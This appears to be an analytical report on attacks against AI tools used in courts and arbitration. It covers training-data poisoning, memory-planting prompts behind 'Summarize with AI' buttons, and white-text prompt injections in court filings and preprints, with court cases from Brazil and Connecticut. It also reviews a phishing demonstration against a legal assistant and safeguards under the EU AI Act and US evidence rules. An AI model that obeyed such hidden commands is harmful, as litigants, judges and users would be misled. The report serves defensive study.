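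DFRLab also tested what Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had memorised by giving it the opening sentence of known articles to complete. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A Chinese network's articles had left only blank pages in the archive, because its sites load their text with a script that the crawler doesn't run. The number of pages an operation publishes is therefore a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. The test could not cover Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

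The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found state-coordinated media in open training data, tested its effect in pretraining experiments, and examined the answers of commercial models. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, so the pretraining experiments are important for testing causation. A government that controls its press could have this influence without intending to manipulate AI.

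### Hidden instructions and planted memories

Researchers can measure attempted attacks without querying a model by counting hidden instructions in documents. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes a search of the preprint server arXiv that found 18 manuscripts with instructions to AI reviewers, after *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice in July 2025. The search looked for phrases such as a demand for a positive review. The count is a minimum because the search would miss any other wording, and because authors can insert the text for the review and remove it before they publish. The instructions consistently asked for something that benefited the authors. Some authors might say that they meant to catch reviewers who relied on AI, but a harmless odd phrase would have been enough for that.

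Preprints are public, so outsiders can search them. Only employers can search the job applications they receive, and only a tribunal and the parties can search most case files.

Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies in 14 industries trying to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, using more than 50 different prompts. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already written into the link. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this instruction, it can affect later conversations on other subjects (Help Net Security, *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you*).

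These figures show that ordinary businesses will try this, but they do not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed. An adjudicator who used the same assistant for browsing and case work could unknowingly bring a surveying firm's self-recommendation into a dispute.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people corrupt training data openly. Nightshade, a program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that are hard to see. For example, an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has the caption "dog", but its features look closer to a cat's to a model in training. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Nightshade is meant to make it costly for developers to use artists' work without permission. In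 2026, other campaigners set out to corrupt training data more generally, as a protest against AI development.

The Nightshade paper demonstrates the effect on models trained for the study. Outsiders have little chance of confirming it in a commercial model, because they would need to know that the altered pictures were in the training data and how the model would have behaved without them. Download counts for the program do not establish either. Developers may also filter out altered pictures or keep using older collections, and a company that found damage before release would have no reason to announce it.

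### Tampering that nobody finds

There seems to be no credible survey of how often organisations find tampered data in their AI systems. Even a well-run survey would be hard to interpret as a measure of how common tampering is, because organisations can report only what they have detected.

Suppose that 3.8% of organisations say they have found tampering, and that 2% of those with clean data raise a false alarm. The share that really has tampered data is then

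(3.8% − 2%) / (d − 2%)

where d is the chance that an organisation with tampered data detects it. If d is 20%, the true share is 10%. If d is 56%, about what the best-equipped auditing agent achieved against malicious fine-tuning, the true share is 3.3%, and if d is only 5%, it is 60%. The same survey answer is compatible with all three. Nobody knows d for real attacks, because the laboratory figures come from attacks that researchers planted, and the attackers who take most care to avoid detection have the lowest d.

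Prevalence is easier to estimate where a thorough check exists. A tribunal could draw 1,000 past filings at random and check them with Murray's program, set to report all hidden text. If the program found hidden instructions in three, the true rate would probably be between about 0.06% and 0.9%. The program would not detect false invoices, so the tribunal would have to measure roofs to find those.

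## Court cases and other reported incidents

A court that finds a hidden instruction in a filing can order the person who planted it to explain, which researchers counting such text in public documents cannot do. Courts in Brazil and the United States began issuing such orders in 2026, and two of their decisions describe in detail the attempt, how it was discovered and why the court punished it.

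### Parauapebas

In the Brazilian town of Parauapebas, a machine operator sued his employer, a farm, for about R$842,500 in overtime and other payments. His two lawyers put a line of white text on a white background in the initial petition. It instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command. On 12 May 2026, the judge awarded the worker part of his claim and fined the lawyers. Sagin, who heads a state bar association's AI committee, quotes the judge's reasoning in the commentary *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

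Reports differ on who discovered the text. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, it was flagged by Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use to analyse filings and draft decisions. Galileu blocked the suspicious passage, and the judge then changed the font colour and read it. Sagin credits the judge with noticing irregularities in the document, and argues that Brazilian courts rely mainly on human review and have few automatic filters. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* quotes the judge as writing that the court found the text while processing the petition through Galileu, which fits both versions. A tribunal buying similar protection would need to know which version is right.

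The instruction did not affect the outcome in either version. The employer never filed a defence, so no opposing lawyer's AI drafted one, and the worker won by default.

In Brazilian procedure, a defendant "contests" a petition by filing an answer. The lawyers said they had meant the text to affect this answer, which opposing lawyers write, not the judge. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that they called the text an attempt to protect their client from AI. The judge held that they had targeted any AI tool that the opponent or the court might use. Even on the lawyers' account, the text could have distorted the decision, because the court would have received a poor defence that contained nothing suspicious.

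The judge treated the text as an offence against the dignity of justice, for which Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure allows a fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim. He set the fine at 10%, or about R$84,250 (US$16,000), and made the two lawyers jointly liable. The code normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, but he held that this protection does not cover sabotage of the courts. He did not punish the client, who had no part in drafting the petition. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the text, so proof of harm was unnecessary.

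The Pará bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they said they would appeal the fine. According to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, one of them said separately that she worked in other areas of law and had not seen the case file before the judgment.

A fine of this size deters people only if courts find such text often enough. Suppose a hidden instruction adds 1% of the claim's value to the expected award if nobody notices it, and nothing if somebody does. A fine of 10% of the claim's value outweighs the gain once the chance of detection exceeds about 9%. A lower chance might deter lawyers, who also risk suspension and would usually receive only part of any extra award. It would not deter a client in the same position as the machine operator, who kept his award and paid no fine.

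### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court over access to health records, among other complaints. In July 2026, Elliott filed a motion with tiny white text at the top and bottom. In that text, Elliott instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with the motion and to treat a court clerk's earlier ruling as an error to correct in Elliott's favour.

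*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text in pleadings, but Elliott did it again, hiding a greeting and a link to a video in a filing on the morning of the hearing.

The instruction had no effect on the ruling. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He did use AI for other work. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes him as saying that Google's Gemini translated the Brazilian decision for him and that a legal research service's AI features helped him check his authorities. A court that does not use AI to review filings can therefore still expose an AI tool to hidden text,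 for instance if a judge asks a chatbot to translate a foreign exhibit.

Spader found no American decision that directly addressed the issue, so he relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message that one side sends to the judge without the other's knowledge. Courts restrict such messages because the opponent cannot answer them. He added that it would be plainly improper for a party to have an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror during a trial.

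The comparison is imperfect because Elliott's opponent had the same file and could have revealed the text by copying it into a word processor. In practice, this matters little if the opponent has no reason to look.

The hidden text had not harmed the ruling, so Spader could not base the sanction on harm. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, and he compared the text to a concealed falsehood that its intended victim never reads. The judge in Parauapebas had taken the same view. Under this approach, courts do not have to establish that hidden text changed a decision, which would be difficult because it requires knowing what the tool would have produced without the text. Neither judge had to determine whether the technique works.

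Elliott defended the text as an audit of the court's systems. Elliott said that some earlier orders, which consisted only of the word "DENIED", raised doubts about whether anyone was reading the pleadings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes an email in which Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would discover the text, or an AI system would process it and so confirm that the court used one.

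The argument leaves out the danger that an AI follows the instruction, the court grants the motion and nobody learns why. A favourable ruling also would not have proved that the court used AI, because a human judge might have granted the motion. Elliott could have tested for AI with a hidden request to include an unusual but harmless word. Spader did not find the explanation credible, and he called it "stunning" that Elliott kept hiding messages after receiving notice of the hearing.

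404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it, and that the text raised a concern about credibility. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT can resist such commands. 404 Media described only one trial and no comparison with a copy that lacked the hidden text. Spader had also denied the motion, so ChatGPT might have rejected it regardless of the hidden text. ChatGPT's later explanation does not establish what influenced its ruling.

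Spader sanctioned Elliott by withdrawing permission to file electronically and requiring paper filings delivered in person. He allowed the case to continue and said Elliott could still use AI to prepare filings. The sanction suits the offence because white text leaves no ink on a printed page. Elliott objected that clerks scan paper filings, so light grey text could still reach a computer. This is possible, since Murray found that character recognition can sometimes read text too faint for people to see.

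### More hidden text in Brazil

Brazilian courts reported many more cases in 2026. The table draws on Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026), Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) and Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). The last also promotes a company's hidden-text detector, so its warnings about the scale of the problem deserve some caution.

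| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Who or what found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state court, May | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons to the defendant | Judges using AI tools under supervision | Fine of ten minimum monthly wages; claims rejected |
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais, May | Summaries that favour the claimant over a bank | The bank's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
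| São Paulo labour court | A draft judgment dismissing the claim | Not reported | Fine of ten minimum monthly wages |
| Superior Court of Justice, September | A reading of a criminal appeal that favours the defence | The judges hearing the appeal | Referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| Supreme Court, September | Success of the appeal | The court's technology department | Fine of two minimum monthly wages; referral |
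| Supreme Court, October | Refusal of all commands to GPT | The court's security software | Fine of R$5,000; referral |

The São Paulo commands asked for routine first steps that a court might take before hearing from the defendant. An AI tool that sorts new cases could well handle such requests, and the defendant would not yet be there to object. One petition with this text, in a case against a bank, dated from 2025, but the court did not identify the text until May 2026. Any tool that processed the petition before then could have read the command without anyone noticing.

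In September, the Superior Court of Justice also fined a municipality 10% of its case's value because its attorney's appeal contained a hidden command. Unlike most litigants, public bodies appear in court repeatedly, so they could put the same text in many filings.

Some of the text may have had another purpose or been included by accident. The lawyer in Ibirité, whose command appeared on all 20 pages of an appeal, called it an accidental "technical residue". Estado de Minas quotes a warning that lawyers can copy a command into their own filings from a downloaded template or someone else's draft. Brazil's highest courts have not accepted ignorance of the text as an excuse. A claim of ignorance is easier to believe for a stray phrase than for a command that names the opposing party.

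*Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (Bernardes, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's technical staff classified the command in the October case as a possible attempt to bypass security or override a model's instructions. The command did not ask for a favourable decision. A model that obeyed it would probably have refused to analyse the petition, which could have delayed the case but would not by itself have given the defendant a better result.

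Like Elliott's case, the court's September case had no obvious target. The judge's office said it did not use AI to analyse cases or justify decisions, according to Veja's *Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA*.

Appeals could still change some of these outcomes. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 against another lawyer, but did not make a final decision on them.

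### A fabricated witness

Parties have also tried to deceive courts with AI-generated evidence that contains no command. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a case in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs filed a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that it was a deepfake, an AI-generated video that imitates a real person, and dismissed the case in September 2025.

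The video was misleading evidence aimed at a human judge. Kolakowski had noticed flaws in the witness's face and voice. An AI tool that received only a transcript could not have examined either, and the words alone might have seemed ordinary.

The plaintiffs lost their whole case, while the worker in Parauapebas kept his award and Elliott could continue to sue. If courts treated hidden instructions as they treated this video, a party with a strong case would risk much more by using them.

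### The flaw in vLex's assistant

Hidden text can do more than influence an answer if the software around the model acts on what the model writes. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Vincent, an AI assistant from the legal research company vLex. In the test, which the law firm Jones Walker describes on Mondaq, the researchers hid text in a document and disguised it as a witness quotation. When a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, its answer included the attacker's web address, and a counterfeit vLex login page appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

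vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use the platform, according to Jones Walker, but the test shows only what an attacker could have done and does not establish that anyone did it.

Jones Walker compares the incident with the cases in Connecticut and Parauapebas. In Connecticut, no AI was reading the filings. In Parauapebas, the court's software stopped the text before a model processed it, whereas nothing screened the text before Vincent read it. The firm concludes that the damage depends on whether anything checks a document before the model reads it and on what the software can do with the model's answer.

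The firm also considers hidden text in court filings by far the least dangerous of these threats. That ranking is doubtful for a tribunal that relies on an AI tool to draft findings. An adjudicator might notice a strange login page but would see nothing unusual in a summary that had shifted slightly towards the insurer. Stolen passwords could also threaten the integrity of the file, since a thief could change the surveyor's report if the adjudicator's account had permission to edit documents.

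### Warnings about military and intelligence systems

Governments in a border dispute might use AI to sort satellite images or summarise intercepted messages, and each would benefit from corrupting the other's system. Hershkovitz warns that data poisoning could distort intelligence assessments and military targeting. He adds that an attacker could plant a change that stays inactive until a crisis.

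These warnings are about what could happen. Hershkovitz illustrates the problem with four cases, which are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, a public image collection, the Pravda network, and the warfarin experiment. None was an attack on a military or intelligence system, and the warfarin case was a research study. He concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His conclusion is reasonable for public chatbots and open training data, but the four cases do not show that it holds for weapons or intelligence analysis.

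No military case has been documented, but this is weak evidence that no attack has occurred. A government that found its targeting software poisoned would have good reason to keep this secret, and so would the government responsible. But possible secrecy does not support the warnings about such attacks either, because the public record would look the same if nobody had tried one.

Human analysts and AI systems often draw on the same sources, such as Wikipedia, so a person who checks an AI's answer may consult the same corrupted page. Hershkovitz raises this concern, which applies equally to civilian tribunals. An adjudicator who looks up the price of slate on the website that supplied the tool's database would find the same false price, and might take this as confirmation.

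### Attempts that escape notice

Most of the commands in these court cases were hidden in white or tiny type, a method that is among the easiest to use and to detect. Correio Braziliense points out that the Brazilian cases became public because judges noticed the attempts. The reports therefore omit attempts that went unnoticed, which probably include the more skilful ones.

As an invented example, suppose that parties file 1,000 documents containing text designed to manipulate an AI tool. The text is crude in 800 of them, and courts catch 10% of these. It is well disguised in the other 200, and courts catch 0.5% of these. The courts would then report 80 crude attempts and one skilful one, although a fifth of all attempts were skilful. If 1% of the uncaught crude attempts and 20% of the uncaught skilful ones each changed a decision, about 47 attempts would succeed, and the courts would report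 none of them.

None of these reports describes a decision that changed because of a hidden instruction. This is unsurprising, because a court that finds hidden text before ruling can prevent it from having any effect. The reports would look much the same whether the technique never worked or often worked unnoticed.

The number of cases in Brazil is also a poor guide to how common the practice is there. Brazilian courts use many AI tools, which gives parties more targets, and some of those tools look for hidden text. A country whose courts never search electronic files would report few cases even if its lawyers hid text just as often. The Superior Court of Justice now records attempts in the case files, which should make the detected ones easier to count.

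Brazil could estimate how many hidden commands were missed. Sagin notes that a national archive held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and he argues that a later audit could easily find hidden commands. Investigators could start by searching for phrases addressed to AI, but they would need the original files to see which text had been invisible. To learn whether a command had changed a decision, they would have to run the filing several times through the tool the court had used, both with and without the hidden text.

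## Legal duties and practical safeguards

Courts can punish a litigant's misconduct only after someone notices it. Other duties apply earlier, to the company that builds an AI tool, the tribunal that runs it, and the parties and lawyers who supply it with documents.

### Developers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including tools that help judges research facts and apply the law to a case, and tools used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A tool that drafts findings for a storm-damage tribunal in the EU would probably count as high-risk.

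Article 10 requires the developer to know where the training data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An archive full of an insurer's slanted surveys could fail this test even though nobody hacked it.

Article 15(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. The measures against poisoned pre-trained components matter to a tribunal whose tool is built on another company's general-purpose model.

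The wording of Article 15(5) fits disputes imperfectly, because an insurer is entitled to file documents. A court might still treat the insurer as unauthorised if it hides a command in one of them. The article does not seem to cover the roofer's inflated invoice, because the invoice exploits no vulnerability in the software.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change for adversarial or accidental reasons. Article 15(4) of the Act deals with errors and faults, and requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. One-sided appeals could create such a loop, but a tool that its developer retrains once a year may not count as a system that keeps learning.

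These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. A tool launched in early 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

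### Operators

From the same date, Article 26 will require a tribunal that uses a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The tribunal will also have to ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls them. It controls the price database, but the parties control most of the case file.

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give more detailed advice in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The advice is not binding, and CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only "encouraged" organisations to review it.

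The agencies advise operators to record every change to their data in a signed ledger that staff can add to but not edit. Each person who revises a dataset should sign the revision. Software should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the operator should stop and audit the whole database. Operators should protect user feedback the same way they protect training data.

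The agencies also recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses record a hash of each item when listing it. They estimate that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to poison many such datasets for about $1,000, and some for as little as $60.

Some of the advice would work poorly against a determined interested party. The agencies suggest trusting web material only when it appears on many sites, but the Pravda network has about 150 sites. They also suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance probably reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. If an insurer slanted its surveys a little more each year, the effect would look like drift. Their advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones applies only when there are few poisoned examples. Yet in the 250-document experiment, published later that year, a few hundred poisoned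 documents were enough for the attack to work, however much clean text the researchers added.

Finally, the agencies urge buyers to demand a certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate would help a tribunal sue a supplier that concealed a problem, but it would not protect against poisoned data that the supplier never found.

### Parties and their lawyers

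Bush and Gray argue that a lawyer who hides instructions in a filing may breach three of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own. The three rules require candour towards the court (Rule 3.3) and fairness to the opponent (3.4), and ban conduct that prejudices the administration of justice (8.4(d)). For England and Wales, Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, point to solicitors' duties to act with integrity and to put forward only properly arguable statements and arguments.

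The duty of candour also covers some misleading evidence. Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false, so the householder's lawyer could not file the roofer's invoice if they knew it was inflated. A lawyer who believed the invoice would not breach the duty by filing it. The duty generally does not require lawyers to volunteer facts that hurt their clients, except in hearings where the opponent is absent. Whether the insurer must hand over its five missing photographs therefore depends on the tribunal's disclosure rules, which are often limited in quick, documents-only procedures.

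People without lawyers are not bound by these professional rules, although they can still face sanctions from the court or claims for fraud.

Lawyers also have duties when they receive documents. According to Bush and Gray, a lawyer who runs an opponent's expert report through an AI tool without screening the report or checking the output may breach the duties of competence (Rule 1.1) and supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3). The judge in the Connecticut case gave lawyers a similar warning. He added that AI tools tend to agree with their users, and urged lawyers to use them to test a position as readily as to advance it.

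Patent applicants face a harsher penalty, because hidden text meant to steer a US patent examiner's software could make the whole patent unenforceable. A court would need clear and convincing evidence that the applicant intended to deceive and that the patent office would not otherwise have granted the patent. The courts in Connecticut and Parauapebas, by contrast, punished the attempt alone.

### Courts and arbitrators

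Guidance for courts and arbitrators is mostly voluntary. As Ben Ammar and Shearman describe them, UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts call for information security, human oversight, transparency and systems that can be audited. The 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) emphasises fair procedure, equal treatment of the parties and awards that courts will enforce. Ben Ammar and Shearman suggest using CIArb's templates to agree a protocol at the first case management conference. The protocol would cover the integrity of documents, disclosure of AI use, and remedies for manipulation.

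Parties have reason to take such a protocol seriously. Courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958, but they can refuse on grounds such as unfair procedure or public policy. A party that could show hidden text had distorted an AI-assisted review would probably raise both objections.

US federal courts still have no evidence rule specifically for AI. Experts who rely on an AI tool have to show that it is reliable, but other witnesses may not have to. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

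Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. The committee responsible published a draft in August 2025 and received mixed comments. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised version. The revised rule would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and the opponent would get advance notice. Courts would also consider whether the training data suited the case and whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output.

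The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, and in June 2026 its parent committee sent the rule back for further study. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. After the committee scheduled an October symposium on the drafts, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports one objection, that expensive experts would disadvantage poorer litigants.

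Even if adopted, Rule 707 would cover only AI output that a party offers as evidence. It would apply to an insurer's AI estimate of roof damage but not to a judge's own AI tool. The committee is keeping a separate draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for suspected deepfakes. Under that draft, the challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. An insurer could not make a householder prove that her photograph is authentic merely by calling it a deepfake. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so a photograph retouched by hand would fall under the existing, lower standard.

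The committee saw no urgent need for Rule 901(c), partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. But the survey would have missed any fakes that nobody questioned.

### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure once both sides agree to use the tool. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries. The AI then produces a timeline and summaries of the case, positions and key issues. The parties can send feedback on these to the human arbitrator.

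The parties take no part in the next stage. The AI analyses the key issues, the human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the final version. The AAA-ICDR selects the arbitrator, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft.

A householder could therefore correct a summary that left out her photograph, but she could not detect a hidden instruction that affected only the later analysis. The human arbitrator would be the only safeguard against such an instruction. Editing the summaries also gives each side another chance to slant what the arbitrator reads.

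Mayer Brown notes that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility. But a dispute over an inflated invoice also depends on credibility, even if nobody testifies.

The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI to model how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute before anyone files it. Both sides could use the simulator to rehearse their arguments. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert reported plans to extend the AI arbitrator to other types of dispute later that year.

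### What the main safeguards stop and miss

A tribunal can adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for new laws.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Changes made after the data were recorded | Documents that were false from the start | Signing every legitimate change |
| Screening before reading | Text that people cannot see | Visible commands; false or selective evidence | False alarms and staff time |
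| Independent sources | False prices, laws and measurements | Errors that the sources share | Surveys and subscriptions |
| Showing both sides what the system read | Secret messages to the tool | Poisoned training data; withheld evidence | Loss of confidentiality; easier rehearsal |
| A right to answer | Claims that the opponent can disprove | Claims on which only one side has evidence | Delay |
| Human review of the originals | Findings that the file does not support | Convincing forgeries; errors that the reviewer accepts | Much of the time the tool saves |
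| Logs that allow a rerun | Nothing at the time, but they can expose an attack later | Attacks that nobody suspects | Storage, privacy and keeping old models available |

Provenance records also help after an attack. If a contractor turns out to have slanted its training examples, the builder can use them to trace which models were trained on those examples. Content credentials attach a signed record of a photograph's origin and later edits, though the NSA and its partners caution that this alone does not show whether the content is true. A tribunal that gave extra weight to photographs with credentials would also disadvantage a householder whose phone did not create credentials.

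For screening, Bush and Gray suggest comparing each page with its extracted text, or flattening PDFs to expose hidden content. A mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack, because scanned files and files adapted for blind readers can legitimately contain invisible text. If flattening turns the page into an image, the tool must read the figures from it and may mistake £18,000 for £13,000. Bush and Gray assume that some attacks will still succeed, so they recommend limiting what the tool can do. If it cannot send messages, edit the record or carry notes between cases, a hidden command can damage only the case in which it appears.

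An independent survey would expose the roofer's invoice, but surveying every roof may cost more than it saves. Suppose a survey costs £400 and always detects inflation, and 5% of invoices are £3,000 too high. Surveying every roof would cost £400 per claim to correct an average error of £150. Surveying one in ten at random would cost only £40 per claim, but a party caught inflating an invoice would have to lose at least £30,000 for the risk to deter them. Few householders could pay that, so the tribunal might prefer a smaller penalty and more surveys. Checking the price of slate or the text of a statute costs much less.

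The tribunal would show both sides exactly what the system read by giving them the extracted text of every document, the passages the tool looked up, its stored notes and the operator's instructions. Each side has a strong motive to find a hidden command or a false price in the other's documents. The material could run to hundreds of pages, so software should mark any words that do not appear on the printed page. Releasing the operator's instructions only after both sides have filed would make them less useful for rehearsing submissions in that case, although an insurer could use them in its next case.

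Disclosure is of little use without a right to respond. A householder who has a week to respond might discover that a cited case does not exist or that the tool used the price of the wrong slate. But the tribunal also has to screen each response.

A useful log records the exact text the tool read, the model's version and settings, the material it looked up and the arbitrator's edits. An investigator can then rerun the case several times with and without a suspicious passage. If the tool rejected the claim in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and 5 of 20 without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But if the model had learned something false, it would probably repeat the error with or without the passage.

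The tribunal also needs continued access to the same model, but developers often withdraw old models. The AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for arbitration, because disputes over enforcing an award can arise years later.

### Whether human review is enough

The AAA emphasises that a human arbitrator decides every case. It describes the arbitrator as reviewing the case and the AI's analysis, but does not specify that the arbitrator reads every exhibit. An arbitrator who relied on the summaries would miss evidence the tool had omitted, unless a party pointed it out.

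Even an arbitrator who reads everything may defer to the draft. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. *Automation Bias* (2012), a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

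Judges do not always defer to risk scores, however. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received computer-generated risk scores in some pretrial cases but not others. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

None of these studies tested draft awards. A judge can easily weigh a risk score against other considerations, but a draft award already contains a result and the reasons for it. An arbitrator who disagrees has to find a fault and rewrite the reasoning, so deference may be more common than it was in Dane County. The most experienced radiologists avoided the error 45% of the time. If tampering corrupted 20 drafts in 1,000 and arbitrators corrected them at the same rate, 11 wrong awards would remain.

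Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A stronger safeguard would be for arbitrators to read the originals and record a provisional decision before they see the draft, but this would use up much of the time the tool saves. The AAA reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it does not say how many cases these figures cover.

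To limit the cost, a tribunal could have arbitrators decide only one case in ten, chosen at random, before seeing the tool's draft. Suppose that their decisions matched the draft in 88% of those cases and in 97% of the cases where they saw the draft first. The nine-point gap would be an estimate of how often seeing the draft changed their decisions. Some of those changes would be improvements, because the draft may include something that the arbitrator missed. To find out which were mistakes, the tribunal could ask a second arbitrator, who had not seen the draft, to decide the cases in which the first arbitrator's decision differed from it.
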